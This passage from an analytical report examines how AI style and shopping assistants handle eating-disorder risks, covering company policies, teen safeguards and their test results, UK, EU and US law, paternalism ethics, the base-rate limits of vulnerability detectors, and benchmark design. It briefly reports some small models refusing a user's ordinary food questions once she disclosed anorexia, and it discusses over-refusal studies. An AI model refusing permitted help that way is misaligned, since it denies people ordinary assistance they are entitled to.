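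### Edited selfies and products for sale

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* applies the ban on promoting disordered eating to pictures and video. OpenAI also prohibits editing pictures of real people without their consent. Neither rule clearly covers a user who asks for a slimmer waist in her own selfie, because she has consented and a single edit doesn't obviously promote disordered eating. But in the slimming-filter experiment, people who slimmed their own image fared worst, so the consent rule doesn't cover the case with the most evidence of harm to the user.

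Shopping has separate rules. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) list products that merchants may not sell through ChatGPT. The list includes prescription-only medicines, which rules out semaglutide. One heading mentions supplements, but the entries below it don't include diet supplements that are legal to sell without a prescription. OpenAI could still refuse them, because it reserves the right to remove any product. Pinterest's ban on weight-loss advertising is clearer, but it doesn't cover what an assistant may recommend.

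### What a company can change in a licensed model

A style app often runs on another company's model, so it matters whose instructions the model follows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its edition of October that year, sets out how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
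3. Instructions from the developer of the app.
4. Instructions from the user.
5. Guidelines, which the context alone can override.

OpenAI can vary its system rules by the user's age, and neither the app's developer nor the user can override them. For its other instructions, OpenAI prefers guidelines where possible, partly to avoid paternalism.

Under this ranking, a style app's developer can tell the model never to comment on a customer's figure, and the model should comply even if the customer asks it to comment. But the developer doesn't have to write that instruction. OpenAI aims to give developers "broad latitude" and expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That expectation is reasonable for most restrictions but less reassuring here, because a customer who wants to see thinner bodies may prefer an app that shows them.

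OpenAI also offers ready-made policies to outside developers. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced six, including one on "harmful body ideals and behaviors". Each is a written prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that developers can download and use to check content against a policy. A platform could use them to screen each answer before the user sees it, or to search older posts for violations. The policies are optional and concern teenagers, and OpenAI calls them a starting point that developers should adapt to their own products.

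### Extra rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: putting teenagers' safety first even when other goals conflict with it, encouraging offline support, not condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults, and being transparent. It also lists body image and disordered eating as a risk area separate from self-harm and suicide.

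According to Fox News, OpenAI's chatbot should put protection ahead of a teenager's autonomy when there is a safety risk, and shouldn't help teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers. These limits still apply if the request is presented as fiction or history. OpenAI's examples include refusing a request for an extreme change in appearance.

OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, published a month earlier, is more specific. It calls for assistants not to rate minors' appearance, compare their bodies or coach them in restrictive dieting. The first restriction would stop an assistant from scoring a teenager's selfie out of ten, one of the milder harms that Winecoff and Klyman catalogued. The Blueprint has no equivalent protection for adults.

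OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot that puts these principles into practice. Users get this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes the main safeguard for body image, a setting that makes the model more cautious about content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. Teenagers can't turn it off, but parents with linked accounts may be able to. OpenAI also promised to alert these parents to some conversations about eating disorders.

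Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to engage with teenagers about self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. That could prevent some dangerous answers, but a teenager who wants to know whether her symptoms are serious may also get no reply. Anthropic's *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025) states that the company's own app is for adults only.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

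Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, has published the most detailed criticism. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* reports on more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the August 2026 launch and half after. It rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

The answers about eating disorders were often good. On an account registered to a 13-year-old, ChatGPT refused to set a dietary minimum or help hide symptoms from a parent. It recognized signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a referral. The share of eating-disorder answers that pointed to a hotline, a professional or another medical resource rose from 78% to 83%. None of these answers named a crisis hotline before or after the launch.

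The alerts to parents did much worse. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour in which the supposed teenager explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. OpenAI explained that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts hadn't been linked that long.

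Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. If each conversation has a chance *p* of producing an alert, the chance of getting none in *n* independent conversations is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is the chance that an alert works, the probability of seeing no alerts in 12 conversations falls below 5% once *p* is above about 22%. If only six of the accounts had been linked for long enough, the cut-off is about 39%. Unless the testers were unlucky, alerts on new accounts therefore fail more often than they work. However, the conversations used only four invented teenagers, so they weren't fully independent.

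Parents received four alerts during several weeks of separate testing, including one about disordered eating. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than how serious a disclosure is. That fits the results, but four alerts are too few to establish how the system works.

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so some of the differences between them may not be due to the teenage version. The testers also didn't try image generation or voice, so their results can't show whether a 14-year-old who asks for a thinner version of her selfie will get one.

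Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on the policies for outside developers, and its *Youth AI Safety Institute* discloses that the institute behind these ratings takes money from some of the companies it evaluates. Despite these possible reasons for leniency, Meta AI also received "Unacceptable Risk" and Gemini's teenage version "High Risk". These ratings combine many dangers, so they don't show which assistant is safest for someone with an eating disorder.

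### When the age estimate is wrong

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the company uses to estimate a user's age, such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI can use the estimate to move someone into the teenage version even if they signed up with an adult date of birth.

Any such system has to choose how sure it must be before it treats a user as a minor. Let *p* be the estimated chance that a user is under 18, *M* the harm of treating a minor as an adult, and *A* the cost of treating an adult as a minor. Treating the user as a minor does less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when

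*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, a company should give users the teenage version once the probability that they are minors exceeds 10%. About nine in ten users just above that cut-off would be adults wrongly given the teenage version. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would default to the teenage version when it wasn't confident of a user's age, so it should expect many mistakes of this kind.

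TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have complained about the feature. Adults placed in the teenage version can stay there or prove their age to the outside company Persona with a live selfie or an identity document. OpenAI's help page states that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. In 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI calls the arrangement "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one. Some people with a poor body image may dislike having to take a selfie, although many can use a document instead.

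Mistaking a teenager for an adult is harder to notice than the reverse, because a teenager who gets the adult version has little reason to complain. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger teenagers. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussed middle school and the start of puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. Age prediction might need more than a week of ordinary use to work, but the system should respond faster when a user says they are 13.

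The accounts also show that the way a chatbot talks is not a reliable sign that the protections are on. A parent who sees it address a child as a 13-year-old may assume that they are. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or aren't logged in. Radesky is the paediatrician who reviewed Meta's study of Instagram for Reuters.

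Even if OpenAI estimated every user's age correctly, its extra protection for minors would end at 18. When OpenAI identifies a user as an adult, it turns off the setting that reduces sensitive content and ends any link to a parent's account. The user can turn the setting back on, but someone who welcomes dieting content is unlikely to. The protection therefore ends shortly before ages 20 to 24, when anorexia and bulimia are most common, according to WHO figures.

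### British and European law

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 classifies content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder as "primary priority content", the category of legal material it treats as most harmful to children. The category also includes pornography and content that promotes suicide or self-injury. Social networks and similar services that children are likely to use must prevent them from encountering such content, and search services must minimize the risk of children encountering it.

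A service must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from such content unless it prohibits the content for everyone. This gives platforms a reason to ban it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act covers generated content only in part, because Parliament wrote it for services where users share content or search for it. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that a generated picture that a user shares with others counts like any other post, and that a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. As passed, the Act's duties for sharing and search services don't apply to a chatbot that draws a very thin body for one user without searching or sharing anything, although the same thinspiration could fall under the Act if an assistant found it through a search.

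The Act's rules are lighter for adults than for children. The largest social platforms will have to offer adults tools that reduce how much eating-disorder content they see or warn them about it. These duties come in a later phase than the children's rules, and they help only adults who use the tools.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to provide them with a high level of privacy, safety and security. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those risks include serious harm to physical or mental well-being at any age, though the Act doesn't single out eating disorders. The European Commission classed Pinterest as a very large platform in 2023 and can fine such platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

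The EU's Digital Services Act is the most useful of these laws for adults, because a platform has to consider its recommendations as well as individual posts. If Pinterest offered its assistant in the EU as part of its main service, the risk assessment should cover how the assistant chooses which bodies to show. But Pinterest would first judge for itself which risks are serious and what response is reasonable. If the assistant were a separate app, the same duties would apply only if it had enough users of its own or counted as part of the main service.

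Further rules may follow. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* sets out what the company would like European regulation to contain for young people. That regulation would bind OpenAI itself.

### American state laws

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

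Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. However, the law doesn't name eating disorders, so a court would have to decide whether extreme food restriction counts as self-harm. The law also exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service.

New York has required similar procedures for suicidal thoughts and self-harm since November 2025. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, which fits eating disorders poorly. It also exempts systems that only tell customers about a company's own products and services. A retailer's shopping assistant might qualify for that exemption, though this is less certain for an assistant that remembers a user's tastes and talks to her about how she would like to look.

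Illinois has prohibited AI systems from providing therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and restricts what their suppliers may do with users' data. A style assistant doesn't claim to treat anyone, so neither law is likely to apply to it, even if some of its users are ill.

### An adult with a style assistant

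Suppose a 21-year-old American who is developing an eating disorder uses a style assistant every evening. She asks for summer outfits, then for the same outfits on someone slimmer, and finally for a photo of herself edited to show a smaller waist. She never mentions food or illness.

If the app runs on an OpenAI model, the ban on promoting disordered eating applies, but no single request clearly breaks it. The rules on unhealthy dieting and body shaming don't apply to her because she is an adult. If the app runs on Claude, the ban on harmful idealization is more likely to protect her, but someone at Anthropic or the app's developer would have to decide that a slimmer waist counts as harmful idealization. Editing the photograph wouldn't break the consent rule, since the photograph is hers.

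The laws offer her little more protection. British and European laws don't apply to a service that operates only in the United States, where Pinterest launched its assistant and Ask Pinterest. The state laws cover companionship, therapy and self-harm, but she is using the assistant to shop. She could sue under general consumer protection or product liability law, but only after the harm had occurred, and she would have to show that the pictures contributed to it.

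The developer could voluntarily protect her by keeping her body shape unchanged in edits, or by noticing when her requests have moved in one direction for weeks. None of the American state laws described above requires a style assistant to look for such a pattern.

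## When should an assistant comply, redirect or decline?

An assistant should do most of what adults ask about clothes, food and bodies, take more care when there are signs of illness, and decline a small number of requests, such as one for a picture of an emaciated body to use as motivation. It should decline more readily when the user is a minor. Experiments can show that a picture makes people less satisfied with their bodies, but not how much that should count against an adult's wish to see it, so the answer depends partly on ethics.

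### The case for doing what the user asks

Dieting is lawful, and doctors sometimes recommend it. A woman whose doctor has told her to lose weight has a good reason to ask for a board of lighter dinners, and she shouldn't have to explain it to a shopping app. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. Mill added that if society permits people to do something, it must also permit others to advise it.

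The best reply is that an adult's right to diet doesn't oblige a company to help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. A company that declines to make a picture hardly interferes with anyone's liberty, since the user can open another app. This answers the charge of coercion but not the charge of disrespect. A company that withholds ordinary help because it thinks it knows an adult's interests better than she does treats her as a poor judge of her own life. Grill's *Paternalism* (2012) notes that some philosophers define paternalism by this attitude of superiority.

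The experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm. Aaron Flores, a dietitian, told them that people hold on to beliefs about weight loss as truths although they "are not effective at all". An assistant would take his side in an open dispute if it refused all such advice, and the opposing side if it recommended weight loss to people who had asked about something else. This disagreement is a reason for the assistant to leave the decision to adults and their doctors and not to raise the subject itself.

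Most people who ask about dieting are well. The encyclopedia uses the term "impure paternalism" for restricting a larger group than the one that needs protection. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer houses because it inconvenienced everyone on account of the few who drank too much. A defender of restrictions can reply that a small inconvenience to many people may be worth accepting to prevent a serious illness in a few, as with seat belts. That is a good reply when the inconvenience is small, which depends on what the assistant does instead of complying.

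A refusal can also insult people, or leave them feeling more alone. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. How a model responded largely determined how people felt, and their actual motives for asking made almost no difference. Partial compliance, giving general information without details a person could act on, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

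This is good evidence against curt refusals, but it doesn't show that the assistant should comply. The study measured users' perceptions, and a user may be pleased with an answer that harms her. Developers would also have to train models deliberately for partial compliance. The nine leading models that Zheng and colleagues examined rarely used it, and six reward models, which score answers during training, rated it less favorably than users did.

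### The case for protection

An eating disorder can shape what a user asks for. Winecoff and Klyman report that patients often lower their goal weight as they lose weight, so an image generator could supply a thinner ideal each time the last one stopped seeming thin enough. Complying with such requests may do more to reinforce the disorder than to help the user.

In *Why Even a Liberal Can Justify Limited Paternalistic Intervention in Anorexia Nervosa*, the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins assumes that what is good for a person depends on what that person enjoys or values, and that people can still be wrong about it. Someone makes a "prudential mistake" if she chooses something that leaves her far worse off, by her own standards, than another choice would have. Many people who recover from anorexia after treatment they didn't want are later glad of it. Hawkins agrees that later gratitude isn't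 consent, but argues that it is evidence of how a similar patient would come to feel. If refusing food is about to kill someone who could still recover, forcing treatment on her may therefore save many years that she would value, while restricting her freedom fairly little over a lifetime.

Hawkins thinks force-feeding is only rarely justified. She would not intervene when full recovery is unlikely, and she treats coercion as a last resort because it tends to make later therapy less effective. Declining to make a picture is far milder than force-feeding, so it needs less justification. But its benefit is much less certain, because feeding can prevent an imminent death and nobody has shown that withholding a picture prevents anything comparable. The argument supports small interferences where there is evidence of illness, but gives little support to a general ban.

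The best reply to the claim that illness shapes the person's wish is that many people with eating disorders can still make their own decisions. The clinical research on capacity described below addresses how many can.

A picture that a user posts can affect other people, which is Mill's ground for interference. Some people who see it will not have asked to, and some will be ill. But users keep many pictures to themselves, and a platform can let someone make an image without recommending it to anybody. The effect on others is therefore a better argument for limiting what a platform spreads than for limiting what it makes in private. It is still some reason to refuse to make the most extreme pictures, because a user can download one and post it anywhere.

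The platform also chooses what to show and makes money from people's attention. Mill hesitated over how to treat people who profit by encouraging what society thinks harmful. He saw a case for closing public gambling houses while leaving people free to gamble at home, but would not say whether it succeeded. He was firmer about sellers of strong drink, whose interest in promoting drunkenness he called "a real evil". He thought this interest justified special restrictions on sellers, but not prohibition, because drink also has legitimate uses and people need someone to sell it.

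Discovery platforms resemble the drink sellers, since their pictures also have legitimate uses. A platform should hold the pictures it volunteers to a stricter standard than its answers to explicit requests. Volunteered pictures include suggestions for what to view next, push notifications and the slim body that appears when somebody asks only for a coat. A defender of the platform can fairly argue that a user who types a request prompted the result herself, and that the company would have earned as much by showing her sofas, but this defence doesn't cover pictures she didn't request.

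Changing a default takes nothing away from the user. The argument for "nudges", as the encyclopedia describes it, is that any arrangement of choices makes some of them more likely, so whoever arranges them can't avoid influencing people. The usual objection is that nudges work on people without their knowledge. A company can address this by telling users that its assistant shows a range of bodies by default and that they can change this. Telling them may not weaken the default much, since in a study of end-of-life care a default worked just as well when researchers told people about it.

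### Overriding a choice and checking it

Mill thought that a bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to reflect.

Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't voluntary enough to be the person's own, or to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will sometimes override a choice even when she knows it is voluntary and informed. Joel Feinberg defended the soft version in *Harm to Self* (1986), which Grill calls arguably the most influential modern work on the subject. Richard Arneson replies in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's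 arguments against hard paternalism are the best available, but that they fail.

The dispute between soft and hard paternalists matters less for an assistant than for a hospital. Even if Arneson is right, a company that overrides a competent adult should be able to show that doing so does more good than harm, and for most pictures it can't. An assistant also nearly always has time to give a warning or ask a question, so both sides can agree that it should usually do that first. They would still disagree about an adult who has understood the warning and wants the picture anyway.

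### Who can decide for herself?

Doctors call the ability to make a treatment decision "capacity". Under the usual American standard, a patient has it if she can understand the relevant facts, see how they apply to her, reason with them and communicate a choice. Anorexia is a hard case because patients often pass such tests while refusing food they need to survive.

*Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 adult women with anorexia who had been ill for almost nine years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed 223 physicians who treat eating disorders and found that 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the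 United States thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions.

English courts have tended to find that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide about their treatment. Judges did so in all three cases that *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* examines, and one described the fear of gaining weight as "the card that trumps all others". *Problems of Control* explains that, under official guidance on the law, a person with anorexia may understand the consequences of not eating and still lack capacity. Critics cited in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* object that some of these judgements are circular, because assessors treat the anorexia as proof that the patient can't decide.

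Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024) take a middle position in *The ability to value*. They argue that clinicians should assess whether a patient can use her values, without judging the values themselves. To make her own decision, she has to have values, have access to them, reason with them and act on the result. A patient who values thinness above everything else might pass this test. One who had decided to eat the fruit her mother brought to the hospital, but physically couldn't, had lost the ability to act on her decision. Harcarik and colleagues would say a patient lacks capacity only if the impairment is substantial and results from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They concede that they have no data on how reliably clinicians could apply the test.

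An assistant can't make this kind of assessment, which requires a long conversation with a trained assessor. The cases also concern refusing treatment that could save a life, and a person who can't make that decision may still be able to choose a coat. A user's disclosure that she has anorexia is therefore not a reason to treat her as incompetent, as some small models in effect did when they refused to answer her ordinary questions about food.

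The account does suggest that conflict in the user's own words is more useful to watch for. Someone who writes "I know these pictures make me worse, but show me more" has said that the request goes against her own judgement. An assistant that responds to the first half of her sentence isn't imposing anyone else's values on her.

Patients seem to care a great deal about how they are treated when others intervene. For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women with current or recent anorexia. All accepted compulsion to save a life, and many were grateful for treatment they had resisted. Most opposed legal compulsion when life wasn't at risk, saying that recovery needs the patient's cooperation. Their relationships with parents and staff mattered more to them than whether they had lost the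 freedom to choose. Nearly all had been in contact with treatment services, and women who had broken off contact for good might have been less forgiving.

The presumption changes for minors. Mill put the burden of proof on those who would restrict a competent adult, but reversed it for children. Similarly, according to a review by Yan, Yeo and colleagues (2026), *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, clinicians assume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence against it, but have to assess whether a minor does. Malnutrition can also do irreversible damage to a body that is still growing. But restrictive treatment can distress young people and damage their trust in parents and clinicians. Only three of the 40 papers in the review were empirical, so the case for being stricter with minors rests mostly on ethical argument.

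### What a detector would get right and wrong

A company might hope to avoid these questions by detecting who is vulnerable and restricting only them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of an assistant's 10,000 users are vulnerable, and that a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else:

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
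| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only one in five flagged users is vulnerable, even though the detector sounds accurate. If the company refuses requests from everyone it flags, it turns away four other users for each vulnerable one and still misses 60 vulnerable users. A stricter detector that flagged 60% of vulnerable users and 5% of the rest would wrongly flag 485 people instead of 970, but it would miss 120 vulnerable users instead of 60.

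Whether acting on the flags does any good depends on the response. Let *b* be the average benefit to a vulnerable user and *c* the average cost to a well one. Acting on the flags does more good than harm when

240*b* > 970*c*

or when *b* is more than about four times *c*. Suppose that a refusal is worth 6 units to a vulnerable user and costs a well user 2. The result is 1,440 − 1,940, a net loss of 500. A friendly question might be worth only 3 units to a vulnerable user, but if it costs a well user 0.2, the result is 720 − 194, a net gain of 526. The gentler response can win even if it helps each vulnerable person half as much.

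A refusal could also make a vulnerable user worse off, for example if she then takes her request to a forum whose members welcome it. In that case *b* is negative, and no improvement in the detector would justify refusing.

Doing the same for everybody would reach the 60 people whom the detector missed and 8,730 who don't need it. Extending a measure to everybody is worthwhile only if it helps each of the 60 at least 146 times as much as it harms each of the others. Very few measures meet that condition. Leaving out remarks about people's figures may be one, because hardly anyone who asks for a jacket will miss them.

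These figures describe users in general, but some requests are themselves evidence that the user is vulnerable. If half the people who ask an assistant to depict an emaciated body as motivation are vulnerable, the same detector would be correct for 89% of those it flags in that group. It is therefore easier to defend refusing certain requests than refusing users because of the kind of person they appear to be.

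Errors also build up over time. If a healthy user has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The true share would be lower because the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, but this buildup is still a good reason to let flags expire. Detecting gradual change also requires storing more data about each user, which Winecoff and Klyman consider a privacy risk. They also consider current emotion-detection software unreliable.

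### Between yes and no

An assistant has more options than complying and refusing. In order of how much they interfere, it can:

1. do what the user asked;
2. do it with a safer default, such as varied bodies and no comments on anyone's figure;
3. do part of it and say which part it has left out;
4. ask a question or suggest another direction before going on;
5. decline, give the reason and offer something else.

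The assistant should make clear whether it is complying, redirecting or declining. If a user asks for a much slimmer waist and the assistant gives her a slightly slimmer one without explanation, it has deceived her. Pretending there was a technical fault would be no better. The encyclopedia treats even benevolent lies as wrong unless there is a reason that outweighs the wrong. A shopping assistant will rarely have such a reason, because it can say what it won't do.

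Sometimes it is kinder not to ask a question. The psychologist Richard Lopez told Winecoff and Klyman that if a young person is pouring out negative thoughts about herself, an AI tool "should just stop working at that point", so that it doesn't join her in dwelling on them. That danger is real, but ending the conversation abruptly could feel like rejection. An assistant can stop discussing her body and still offer to help her contact someone. If she describes immediate physical danger, getting her to emergency help comes first.

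### Limits that users set for themselves

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Grill uses the story to show that holding someone to a limit she has chosen isn't ordinary paternalism, because she consented to it in advance. Some philosophers call this practice "self-paternalism".

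An assistant could offer limits of the same kind. A user might tell it never to alter her body in photographs, show her weight-loss content or before-and-after pictures, or comment on her figure. These limits apply only to users who ask for them, whereas a detector may also restrict others, and they can protect users whom a detector would miss.

The difficulty comes when she changes her mind. Grill calls it an open question how far, and for how long, a person may bind her future self. Research participants, for instance, can withdraw at any time. A limit she could remove instantly would be of little use on a bad evening, but a permanent one would be wrong for someone who has recovered and wants to train for a race. A reasonable compromise is a waiting period of a day or two, which suits the ambivalence many patients describe. She could also choose a friend who has to agree before the limit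 is removed, much as people appoint a guardian in case they become incapacitated.

The argument for these limits is ethical rather than based on trials. They help people who know they are at risk, but many people with eating disorders don't believe they are ill. Offering the settings to everyone at sign-up would reach a few more of them without singling anyone out. The company should also keep users' limits out of its advertising systems, because the limits may reveal an illness.

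### Seven requests

The responses below assume that the user hasn't set any limits. Some company rules are already stricter, especially for teenagers.

| Request | Adults | Minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outfit board | Comply, with varied bodies by default | The same |
| Results for the user's own slim build | Comply, without praising slimness | Comply, keeping to clothes and fit |
| A photo of the user edited to look much thinner | Decline to change the body and offer other edits, or comply after a warning if there are no signs of illness | Decline to change the body and offer other edits |
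| An emaciated body as motivation | Decline, explain and offer support | Decline, offer support and encourage the user to tell a trusted adult |
| A weight-loss meal board | Comply with varied, ordinary meals, without targets or pictures of bodies | Offer regular meals instead and suggest a doctor or dietitian |
| The same board with signs of relapse | Pause the weight-loss part, ask how the user is and offer meals that fit a recovery plan | Decline the weight-loss part and encourage the user to tell a parent or her care team |
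| Art about recovery | Comply, without emaciated bodies by default | The same, with more care over pictures of illness |

The outfit board is the easiest case. Experiments support showing varied bodies, at least for their short-term effect on viewers. Treating that as enough reason to make varied bodies the default for everyone is a judgement, but a minor one, because users can ask to see a dress on a particular build.

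A slim woman who asks to see jeans on a model of her build wants to know whether they will fit. She should get the same help as a larger woman who makes the same request, and treating her build as a symptom would insult her. A little evidence from research on avatars suggests that a likeness is harmless if it is no slimmer than the person. The assistant should also avoid praising her slimness, though this is a judgement based on what clinicians say about reinforcing the link between thinness and worth. If she then asks for the same jeans on thinner and thinner models, she is no longer asking about fit, and the assistant can kindly say so and bring the conversation back to the jeans.

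The edited photograph is the most debatable of the seven cases. The picture is hers, she may never show it to anyone, and adults have long been free to retouch their own portraits. But people in the slimming-filter experiment fared worst when they slimmed their own image, though nobody has tested an assistant that redraws the whole body. Declining is probably the better policy, because an assistant can instead change the light, the background or the clothes and give most people a picture they like. This is a judgement, and a company could reasonably let an adult go ahead after a plain warning. If she then asks to be made thinner still, the assistant should decline, because patients' goals tend to shift. There is almost no experimental evidence on minors, so the case for declining their requests rests on their age and on how little they lose.

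A picture of an emaciated body is dangerous as motivation, whoever asks for it. Experiments show that pro-anorexia material lowers body satisfaction, and that thinspiration does so more than fitspiration. No experiment shows that declining such a request helps the person who made it, so the decision to decline rests on a judgement that the picture has almost no value for that purpose and that a company shouldn't make it. A sober medical illustration may be suitable for a nurse who needs a picture of severe malnutrition for a lecture. When the assistant declines, it should avoid scolding. It can say that it won't make pictures like that because they can hurt people, ask whether something has been hard lately, and offer to find someone the person can talk to.

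When an adult asks for a weight-loss meal board, the evidence doesn't settle whether the assistant should comply. Restrictive eating predicts later eating disorders, but some people need to lose weight for their health, and experts disagree about what to tell them. An assistant that complies is choosing to respect the adult's own decision. It can still make the board safer, with little downside, by choosing meals that people would enjoy anyway and leaving out images of slim bodies. If a dietitian has given the user a plan, the assistant can look for recipes that fit it without setting targets of its own.

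An assistant should be more cautious with teenagers, because clinicians warn that casual dieting at that age can quickly turn into extreme restriction. In *AI and Teen Diet Risks* (2025), Kerry Gallagher advises parents to point teenagers to physicians, dietitians and strength coaches, and to explain that AI isn't qualified in these areas. If a paediatrician has recommended a change of diet, the assistant should still help the teenager with cooking, preferably with a parent involved.

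Signs of relapse should change how an assistant responds to an adult too. Suppose a user said last month that she was in recovery, and now she wants to cut out foods she had only just begun to eat again. Winecoff and Klyman cite interviews with people with a history of disordered eating, some of whom said that repeated weight-loss advertisements had revived unhealthy fixations after they had made progress. This is evidence of a risk, but it comes from a few people's accounts of advertising, not from a test of assistants. The assistant may be wrong about what it has noticed, so it should raise it as a question that she can correct, such as "You said last month that you were adding foods back. Is this board still part of that?"

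If she says that she is fine and still wants the board, the assistant should probably keep helping with regular meals but leave out the weight loss. She can still plan her own diet, and a mistake could set her recovery back by months. Reasonable people could disagree, and a strict soft paternalist would say the assistant has checked and should now comply. A clear statement from her that her clinician has approved the plan should be a strong reason to comply. The assistant shouldn't contact anyone on an adult's behalf unless that person has arranged it in advance.

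An assistant should comply with requests for art about recovery, such as a watercolour of a woman eating breakfast with friends. People with eating disorders have described losing support and a record of their own lives when platforms removed their posts. Erin McAweeney, who studied online communities at the research company Graphika, warned Winecoff and Klyman that removing everything also removes material that reduces harm.

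Requests are harder to judge when the artist wants to show how ill she was. Clinicians and patients have reason to fear that other patients will use such a picture as thinspiration, but no experiment has compared paintings of illness with photographs of it. An assistant could suggest an image that conveys the meaning without showing the body, such as an empty chair that somebody fills in the next panel. If an adult still wants to show the body, the assistant could help her draw it in less detail, and the platform could let her keep the picture without recommending it to strangers.

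## How can such a policy be evaluated?

Before launch, a company can check whether its assistant follows the policy by sending it a large set of requests and grading the answers. Finding out whether the policy helps users takes longer, because it requires measuring how people feel and behave after weeks of using the assistant. A full evaluation has five stages: defining harm, writing requests, grading answers, measuring over-refusal (declining or diluting harmless requests) and studying real users. Most published work on assistants and eating disorders does not include the last stage.

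### Defining harm

A test can detect only the harms its designers have defined. MLCommons' first benchmark, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), left out fad diets and negative body image. Version 1.0, *AILuminate* (2025), lists disordered eating among the things a model must not enable, encourage or endorse, but still has no category for body image. It also lets a model encourage actions "for which self-harm is not the desired result". This exception could cover dieting, since most people who diet don't want to hurt themselves.

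Under the same rules, health advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and graders don't check whether the advice is accurate. A severe diet plan that ends by suggesting the user see a doctor would fail only if the grader recognized it as disordered eating. The benchmark also tests only single text requests, so it can't detect problems that develop over a conversation or appear in a picture.

Most safety tests define harm by what the model produces. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 sets of safety categories and could reliably classify 144 definitions. Of these, 104 described the model's output, 25 described the user's intent, and only 15 described the user's state or the effect on the user. This is a serious limitation for eating disorders, where harm depends heavily on who is asking.

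Some of the classifications are debatable. Egal and Taskin classified every category in KORA, a child-safety benchmark for text chatbots, as describing output. One category covers content that "inadequately responds to" eating disorders, but a grader can hardly judge whether a response is adequate without considering the user.

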